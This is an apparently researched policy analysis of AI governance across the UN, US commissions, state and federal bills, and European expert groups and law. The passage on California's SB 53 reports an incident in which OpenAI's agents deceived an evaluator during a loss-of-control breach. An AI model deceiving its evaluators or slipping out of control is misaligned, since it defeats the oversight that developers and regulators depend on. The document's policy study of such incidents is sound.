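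The agreement has been signed, but it is too early to say whether the institution will set standards, distribute computing power or mainly hold conferences. It could provide some of what the Advisory Body recommended and governments have not delivered, such as shared training and equipment. But it could also widen the coordination gap if its members adopt standards incompatible with those used elsewhere.

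### The American alternative

The United States prefers voluntary arrangements with chosen partners. The main one is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It is a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and Argentina, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

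American officials cite growth and security as their reasons. They want quick adoption and fear that UN rules would stifle the technology, as their delegate warned when the Assembly appointed the Panel. The country's lead in computing power probably matters too, since it has little to gain from rules that 192 other states help to write and can offer access to its technology on its own terms. US federal policy also favors voluntary measures and puts adoption first.

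Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up and easy to adjust. But partners can't rely on them when interests diverge, and a country with nothing to contribute to the supply chain may not be invited. The UN's advantage is that every state is already a member.

Governments can belong to more than one camp. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, and the EU joined while telling the UN that the world needed multilateralism. For many governments, it makes sense to get chips from one group and models from another, and to have a vote at the UN.

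### The task for May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). On 16 October 2026, the President of the UN General Assembly chose the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis to co-chair it. The co-chairs must also hold the consultations on "common understandings" in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The General Assembly provided for annual Dialogues but set locations for only two, and it may use the review to decide whether to hold more.

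Outside advisers want much more from the process. Camelli and de Mooij proposed a negotiated "roadmap" with six annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models. Aneja and Gupta want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. Neither proposal fits easily with a mandate for consultations, and Chatham House says outright that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

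Costa Rica made a smaller proposal in Geneva, which Chatham House reports as "minimum viable interoperability". By 2027, willing countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, tests in several languages and incident reports that regulators in all of them can read. The proposal doesn't require the United States or China to accept limits on its companies. A common format for incident reports would also restore part of the Advisory Body's second recommendation that the resolution left out.

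## Commissioned reports and legislation in the United States

The United States opposes the UN's work on AI, but American officials have commissioned several reviews of their own. Four advisory reports stand out. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) to advise on AI in defence and security. The State Department paid a small company, Gladstone AI, for a plan to prevent catastrophes. House leaders of both parties set up a task force of representatives to advise Congress. The governor of California asked a group of academics for principles after he vetoed an AI safety bill.

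### Recommendations written as bills

The NSCAI had 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and other members came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so companies that stood to gain from more federal spending on AI were well represented. In its final report of March 2021, the commission concluded that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. Its *Appendices and Blueprints* includes draft legislative language and a table of the funding needed.

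A commission that drafts legislative text saves congressional staff a good deal of work. If it only advises the Pentagon to hire more AI experts, staff must still find the right statute to amend, choose which official to empower and set a deadline. If the commission has already done this, a sympathetic member can offer its text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy act that Congress has passed every year for six decades. The proposal then doesn't need to pass as a separate bill.

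A sister body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, worked the same way. FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) reports that the commission turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft law, and that 22 of its provisions were included in the 2021 defence act. FDD, a Washington think tank, houses the commission's successor and has an interest in presenting its work as a success, but the provisions did become law.

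The best count of NSCAI recommendations in the same 2021 act is 19, from Tara Rigler, a former spokesperson for the commission, in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. The act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, so it drew on earlier recommendations. For the 2022 act, CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, says only that "several" were included. Nobody seems to have published a total across the later acts, so it is impossible to say whether the NSCAI did better than other national security commissions not prompted by a crisis, which according to FDD usually see roughly 31% of their recommendations fully adopted.

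A count of enacted recommendations would also mix large changes with small ones. A generous count could include a section of the 2022 act that, as Stanford HAI summarises it, lets the defence secretary study whether shared data repositories for military AI would be feasible. More usefully, ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, an entry in a database of AI laws, shows that Congress ordered the defence secretary to report every year on the NSCAI's recommendations to the Pentagon.

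| NSCAI recommendation | What followed | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| A national computing and data resource for AI researchers | A pilot since January 2024, with no permanent statute | Carried out in part |
| Federal incentives for chip factories in the United States | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Carried out |
| A commitment that only humans may authorise nuclear strikes, with similar ones from China and Russia | US policy since 2022, and a joint statement with China in November 2024, but nothing similar from Russia | Carried out in part |
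| A technology council in the White House, led by the vice president | No such council | Unanswered |

The commission was not solely responsible for what Congress did. Chip subsidies had powerful supporters in both parties, who were worried about dependence on Taiwan. Rigler also credits the commission with the State Department's new cyberspace bureau, but the Solarium Commission had recommended one too.

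### A licence to train a model

According to VentureBeat, work on the Gladstone plan began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and involved conversations with more than 200 people, including researchers at the leading AI companies and national security officials. The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), proposed measures ranging from export controls to a new federal regulator and a treaty-based international agency, according to the forum post *AI Safety Action Plan*.

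The regulator's main tool would have been thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to produce a model. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, whereas nobody knows in advance what the model will be able to do. Under the plan, a developer would need the regulator's permission to train and release a model above the lower of two thresholds, and training a model above the higher one would be illegal.

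Compute is a convenient but crude measure of a model's capability, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. The plan suggested, as an example, a ceiling just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini, then the leading models. A ceiling set there and never raised would have outlawed nearly every frontier model since. People who believed the plan's warnings wanted that result, but for everyone else it was an enormous sacrifice to make on the evidence available in early 2024. The plan left the exact figure to the regulator, which would have had to defend it against companies that had already ordered chips for larger models.

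An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 had already set a milder federal threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The plan's title page says that the views in it do not reflect those of the State Department or the government. The department does not seem to have responded to the plan's substance, so the proposed ban above a compute ceiling remains unanswered. Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly declined to create a licensing system, which amounts to rejecting that proposal, though not as a reply to Gladstone. Washington's stated opposition to multilateral AI governance also amounts to rejecting the proposed treaty.

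The plan was politically difficult, and the State Department was also a poor fit to receive it. The department negotiates treaties and helps administer export controls, but it cannot license AI companies or create an agency to do so. A report to Congress with a drafted bill might also have failed, but legislators would have had to vote on the bill or shelve it.

### A task force of legislators

The 24 members of the House AI task force belonged to the body they were advising. Their report of 17 December 2024 contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to Iyer and Hendrix (2024) in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. The chapters ranged from farming and energy to privacy and copyright, but none dealt specifically with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

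The Bipartisan House Task Force on AI preferred small steps through existing agencies to a single AI law. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) write in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* that its purpose was to set out the regulatory standards and congressional action that AI needed. The report came out with only a few legislative days left in the year, and NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* correctly described quick action as unlikely.

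| Task force recommendation | What Congress did by late 2026 | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Give victims of harmful AI fakes the tools they need | The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images only | Carried out in part |
| Train teachers and pupils to understand AI | Provisions in a discussion draft | Accepted without action |
| Strengthen the federal work on AI standards and testing | Provisions in the same draft | Accepted without action |
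| Study how state and federal AI laws overlap | In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out 99 to 1 | Accepted without action |

The one enacted law owes little to the task force. The Senate had passed a version of it two weeks before the report appeared. The last row is the most telling. The task force had treated federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, as a complicated matter that needed study. Five months later the House voted to override the states first. Its draft of 2026 does order a report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, but on federal obstacles to innovation. (The "accepted" grades are slightly generous, since they rest on bills from some members rather than a reply from Congress as a whole.)

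### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024, while Congress was studying AI risk, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them for violations.

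Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He asked for a firmer empirical basis and objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although a small specialised one might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people used a model for anything risky, and thought it could give the public a false sense of security. On the same day he announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace would help the state develop better guardrails.

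Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was published in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. Its principles depend on one another. Outsiders can learn what a company has promised from its published safety policies, and independent testers can check whether the company keeps those promises. Employees may know of problems that the testers never see, and incident reports record problems that no one caught beforehand.

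Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026 and follows the principles unevenly.

| Principle in the report | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency about data, safety, security, testing and effects on society | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers publish a report with each new model | Where training data came from, and effects after release | Carried out in part |
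| Third-party assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers | Large developers say how far they used outside evaluators | Any duty to use them, and the legal protection | Carried out in part |
| Whistleblower protection, possibly for contractors too | No retaliation against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger | Contractors and most other staff | Carried out in part |
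| Incident reporting by developers and the public | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public has a channel too | Harm short of catastrophe, in most cases | Carried out in part |
| Thresholds that do not rest on compute alone | 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Any test of what a model can do | Carried out in part |

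The second row of the table has the largest gap. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Without audits, the state must rely on a company's own account of whether it follows its framework, or on an employee who speaks up. Researchers who probe a model without permission can still lose their accounts or be sued for breaking the company's terms of use, which is why the report recommended protecting them. However, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including models the public never sees.

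OpenAI's breach at Hugging Face suggests that the incident rule in California's SB 53 is too narrow for a state that wants early warnings, because it is unclear whether the rule covers even this prominent case. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Deception is a separate ground, but it applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did deceive an evaluator, but lawyers could dispute whether that met all of these conditions.

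SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed, use the same compute threshold, so his objection to size as a measure does not explain the different decisions. The bills differ in what they require of developers. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish information and be honest, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The report's influence is easier to establish here than in the other three cases. SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the safety frameworks and incident reports within weeks of the final report. The law's opening findings credit the working group with sound principles. But these ideas predate the report, since SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protection and incident reporting with a 72-hour deadline. That also weakens the claim that the incident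 rules in SB 53 came from the Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared months after SB 1047 was vetoed. The California group probably gave a cautious governor political cover, in the form of a respectable account of which parts of the vetoed bill he could accept.

### Executive Order 14409

New York and Illinois followed with their own frontier AI laws, while the federal government chose a voluntary scheme. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up the scheme.

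A developer may ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency decides based on classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer may let the government examine the model for up to 30 days and let it help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get early access.

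The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to those partners, which can be well before the public gets it. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it is short for finding dangers that nobody thought to test for.

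The choice of tests matters more than the number of days. The order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. It also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds something alarming, so officials would have to persuade the developer to wait.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Officials therefore cannot make the voluntary scheme compulsory on their own, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Another clause preserves federal agencies' existing legal powers, one of which the Department of Commerce used against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same month. American developers need no licence to release a model, but they can suddenly lose the ability to offer it, which may be harder to plan for than a licensing requirement.

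The order cites none of the four reports, and its content suggests a more recent cause. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. He dates a remarkable shift in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

### The bills of 2026

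Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had co-chaired the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the draft "builds on the bipartisan House AI Task Force". Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft cites the task force's recommendations for its provisions on AI education. Another provision, which MeriTalk traces to the task force, would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, a legal basis and $100 million a year. The draft would also put the NSCAI's research computing resource into law, five years after the commission's final report.

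The rules for frontier developers come from a different source. The draft's revenue threshold and deadlines for incident reports are the same as California's. The draft would also have blocked state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called it the best proposed federal framework for frontier safety, but judged that the sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. That judgement is reasonable, because the draft would have replaced laws already in force with a federal office that still had to write its rules. Supporters of preemption can argue that a company can comply with one national standard more cheaply than with fifty state standards. That argument is stronger in principle than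 it was in practice in June 2026, when only three states had passed comparable laws and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described the Illinois law as new.

On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, all for developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations:

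| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Everyone above the compute threshold | A report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | A published safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years | Continuous assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation |

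The spending test would cover a company that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $60 million, which California's heavier duties do not. The bill also counts loss of control as a reportable incident, and the summary does not mention any requirement that someone be injured. The bill restores the outside audits that California dropped, so it is closer to the California report on third-party assessment than California's law is. Unlike the June draft, the summary has no section on whistleblowers.

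The verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard at least defines how much risk is acceptable, which most company frameworks do not. But it could allow a model expected to cure several diseases to pass with a risk that no regulator would allow in a power station, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who get the cure.

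Unlike the June draft, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. IAPP's *A view from DC* had noted that the draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a release. The secretary would have to state the reasons for a suspension, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model over such a risk in any other way. The bill would therefore supply much of the process missing when Commerce acted against Anthropic, unless the department based its order on other grounds.

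The bill would preempt state law more narrowly than the draft. It would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, and the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. If the bill passes, much of what California adopted from its own report would remain in force only as federal law.

In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), sponsor Erin Houchin points to that week's news of the OpenAI breach, but none of the sponsors mentions any of the four reports. Another sponsor, Scott Peters, was among the members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024.

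The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day by the task force's other co-chair, Ted Lieu, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, revived a second idea from SB 1047. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to take emergency action. Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) connects the bill to the breach.

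*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that went further. The draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Gladstone had recommended government power over model releases two and a half years earlier, but the similarity is too general to be evidence that Senate staff used its plan.

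Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by mid-September. LegiScan's tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed that bill still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

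## Expert groups behind European AI law

The European Union passed a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024, while the US Congress was still studying the subject. Much of the Act's content originated with an advisory group that reported in 2019. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, also began with a committee's study and went on to produce a treaty.

### Seven requirements and 33 recommendations

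The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines, then policy advice. The guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, from human oversight to accountability. *EU ethics guidelines published* lists all seven. It comes from CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder was a member of the group.

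The guidelines were not binding, and their wording later mattered less than the trial of the checklist at the end. The checklist was for developers and for organisations that use AI, and the Commission planned to have them try it out that summer, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

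In June 2019 the group added 33 recommendations for EU institutions and member states. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports that the group called for risk-based governance and a survey of the EU laws that already applied to AI. In the passage most important for the later law, the group asked the EU to "consider the need to introduce" duties for private AI systems that significantly affect people's lives. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) quotes the proposed duties, which were traceability, auditability, oversight before use, redress when something goes wrong, and a mandatory assessment that covers fundamental rights.

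Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate, and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology industry's main Brussels lobby, shared responsibility for the drafting. This probably explains why the request for a law was worded as cautiously as "consider the need".

### The dispute over industry's influence

Twenty-six of the group's 52 experts represented companies or business associations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26, but puts the total membership at 56, with only six members from civil society. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former Nokia executive and sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

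The group argued most fiercely over red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow. It asked the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to propose some. Their proposed red lines were the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, AI systems that hide what they are, and research on autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, industry members threatened to walk out if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in. The published guidelines refer to "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Metzinger (2019) had already complained in slides for a European Parliament event that the text was "strongly industry-dominated".

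Bonefeld-Dahl called the group very diverse, and the Commission pointed to its range of expertise and its balance of countries and sexes. Industry didn't always win, either. When Google's representative suggested pasting in a passage from Google's own guidelines, the other members refused. Nor was the walkout threat peculiar to companies. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become independent of people. The group cut it to a footnote. (Dignum is one of the researchers who in 2026 criticised the UN Panel's account of misalignment.)

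Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received funding from Google and Microsoft, though he says funders never influenced his advice. Outsiders can't check whether any member declared a conflict of interest, because the Commission refused to release the declarations. Seven years later, outsiders can't check this for the UN Panel either.

Metzinger suspected companies of "ethics washing", or prolonging an ethical debate to delay a law. Even so, he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He may have been right about some companies' motives, but the tactic failed, since the group's own June recommendations asked for a ban on mass scoring of individuals and the Commission proposed a binding law within two years.

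Three of the four red lines that industry had succeeded in keeping out of the earlier, non-binding document also came back in some form in the AI Act, which is binding. Article 5 bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. The fourth red line, on autonomous weapons, did not return because the Act doesn't apply to military uses.

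### From white paper to AI Act

The Commission's white paper of 19 February 2020, a discussion document that preceded the bill, used the feedback on the checklist. According to the white paper, as quoted in the Council of Europe's study, existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover "transparency, traceability and human oversight". The group's trial thus helped the Commission identify specific gaps that a statute could fill, which is the best evidence that the group influenced the law.

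Many members were still disappointed. Two of the group's ethicists wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The white paper limited most new duties to high-risk uses, but the group had intended its requirements to apply to AI systems in general.

The Commission kept that limit in its proposal of April 2021. EUobserver reports that it used only five of the seven requirements and explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were "too vague for a legal act". (The group had counted those two as a single requirement, so the footnote does not fully account for the missing pair.)

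The Act became law in June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. It bans a few uses, requires transparency in others, and places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Examples of high-risk systems include those that sort job applicants' CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

| Requirement of 2019 | Article of the Act | What the article demands |
|---|---|---|
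| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Staff must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that fit the system's purpose |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Relevant and representative training data (privacy itself stays under the EU's data protection law) |
| Transparency | 13 and 50 | Instructions for organisations that use a high-risk system, and notice to people who talk to a chatbot |
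| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 and 27 | Checks of the data for bias. Public bodies, some lenders and some insurers must assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 and 53 | Encouragement for voluntary codes. Developers of general-purpose models must record energy use |
| Accountability | 12 and 17 | Automatic logs, and a documented system for managing quality |

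All seven requirements count as partly implemented. Most of these articles cover only high-risk systems, and their duties do not apply yet. The preamble lists all seven in full, but it only explains the law and creates no duties.

The AI Act met the June 2019 request to a similar degree. Developers must assess a high-risk system before they sell it, and people can complain to a regulator or ask for an explanation of a decision. But most developers in fields such as hiring and education do this assessment themselves. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices.

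The EU would probably have passed an AI law without the group. Ursula von der Leyen promised one in July 2019, before she took office as Commission President, and the Commission took many of the law's mechanisms from existing EU product safety law. The group instead influenced which qualities the law requires of AI systems.

### What the group did not foresee

Neither the 2019 guidelines nor the Commission's 2021 proposal had rules for general-purpose AI. Both were based on the assumption that a system has a purpose from which a regulator can judge its risk, but a chatbot has no single purpose.

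ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still amending the proposal. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, Articles 51 to 56. It requires every developer of such a model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

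These duties, which come from a chapter the group never proposed, began to apply in August 2025. Most of the rules that came from the group's requirements are not yet in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The group came closest to this subject in its footnote about long-term risks. The members who found such systems unrealistic had reason to, since in early 2019 no public model could reliably hold a conversation. But the episode is a warning about consensus documents. The group left a minority's worry to a footnote, and within five years legislators had to address part of it in a hurry, without an expert report to start from.

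### The Council of Europe's study of legal gaps

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's governments asked an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The committee adopted its study at an online meeting on 15 to 17 December 2020, which more than 200 people attended, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

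The study's central finding was that there was "no legal vacuum" but that gaps remained. Human rights law already applied to AI, but its provisions were so general that judges in different countries might interpret them differently. No law explicitly guaranteed human oversight, technical robustness or explanations in all cases.

The study's footnotes give two examples of the problem. An online shop could charge users of a certain web browser more, because discrimination law covers sex and ethnicity but not browser choice. The right to avoid decisions made "solely" by a machine can become worthless if a tired official glances at each decision before it goes out.

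A third gap concerned harm to society as a whole. Someone whose rights an AI system violates can go to court, but it is much harder to seek redress for damage to an election or to the independence of judges. The committee also looked at 116 ethics guidelines and found that they agreed on generic principles but differed sharply on how to apply them. For example, they nearly agreed on transparency, but not on whether it meant publishing source code, opening the training data or something else.

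The committee compared several legal forms. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would be strong but unsuited to detailed duties, and it would add cases to a court that already had too many. Amending the data protection treaty would not cover systems that use no personal data. A detailed new convention would give people clear rights, but governments might refuse to sign it. A framework convention, which sets out principles and leaves states to carry them out, would be weaker but easier for governments to accept. The committee recommended a binding convention, without choosing between these last two kinds, together with non-binding guidance for particular sectors.

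### What the Framework Convention kept

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Governments had chosen the weaker form. (The Convention is also one of the instruments that critics accuse the UN Panel of overlooking.)

| Idea in the 2020 study | The Convention of 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
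| Shared principles, including dignity, transparency, equality and privacy | Articles 7 to 13 | The principles survived, in general terms |
| Rights that people can invoke, such as refusing contact with an AI system | States must offer remedies and enough information to contest a decision | No right to refuse, and people depend on national law |
| Independent audits, and power for authorities to audit private systems | Each state must have an effective oversight mechanism | No explicit duty to audit |
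| A ban or moratorium on mass surveillance where essential | States must assess whether some uses need a ban | The state decides what is incompatible with human rights |
| Regular follow-up | A conference of the parties, and reports by each state | Survived |

The negotiators left some of these ideas out, but the study had offered many of them only for possible inclusion. Together, the ideas are graded "carried out in part", the highest grade possible for a treaty that is not yet in force.

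The committee argued that binding duties might be appropriate for private companies because commercial and public interests do not always coincide. The Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each state must address the risks and declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

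A promise to take appropriate measures is hard to break, which is a serious weakness because companies build most frontier models. The Council of Europe probably chose this wording because it wanted countries such as the United States and Japan to sign. The study had warned that a treaty without wider support could make AI rules differ even more between countries.

The provisions on national security changed more. The committee had wanted any exception to have a basis in law and to be "necessary in a democratic society", a test that courts apply case by case. The Convention does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. If an intelligence agency scans faces in a crowd, the government might therefore never have to justify the practice under the treaty, whereas the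 committee's version would have required it to. Matters of national defence fall outside the Convention, in keeping with the Council of Europe's statute.

### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

Signing the treaty expresses support, but only ratification makes it binding. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, five other countries, and the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states signed separately, because the EU acts for them.

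More than two years after the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature, no country has ratified it in its own right. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

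The study had predicted this problem, noting that nobody can oblige a state to ratify, even one that voted for the text. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in 2026, so the treaty may still come into force. The United States signed under President Biden but now opposes multilateral AI governance, so it looks unlikely to ratify.

When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies by implementing the AI Act. Ten weeks later, it postponed the Act's main duties.

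### The Draghi report

In September 2024, four months after the European Court of Auditors had examined the EU's AI ambitions, Mario Draghi published an advisory report that argued in the opposite direction. Von der Leyen had asked Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, how the EU could become more competitive. He warned that low investment, a fragmented market and too much regulation put Europe at risk of falling behind in AI.

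Draghi counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objected that many of these laws prescribe company behavior to prevent harms that might never occur. His example from the AI Act was the compute threshold for general-purpose models, which some leading models already exceeded. He also complained that the Act overlapped with data protection law.

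The complaint that laws overlap is stronger than the complaint that there are too many, since one badly drafted law can be a greater burden than ten clear ones. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may have to satisfy rules on medical devices, personal data and AI, each overseen by a different authority. The burden is greatest for small firms without a legal department.

Draghi's 2024 report made deregulation respectable in Brussels, but it can't be credited with the postponement of the high-risk rules, which it did not ask for. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, a former member of the expert group, asked for a two-year pause. Draghi called for a pause after that, in a speech in Brussels a year after his report, saying it should last until the rules' drawbacks were better understood.

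### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

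Supporters' main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements and relies on these standards to turn them into procedures that engineers can follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as the case for waiting. A company told to make its software "appropriately" accurate can't know whether 95% is enough until a standard sets the threshold. Without standards, large firms would have paid lawyers to guess and small ones might have left the market.

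This argument justifies delaying the duties until the standards exist. The Commission first proposed something close to that, with the December and August dates as the latest possible start dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies certainty but means the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

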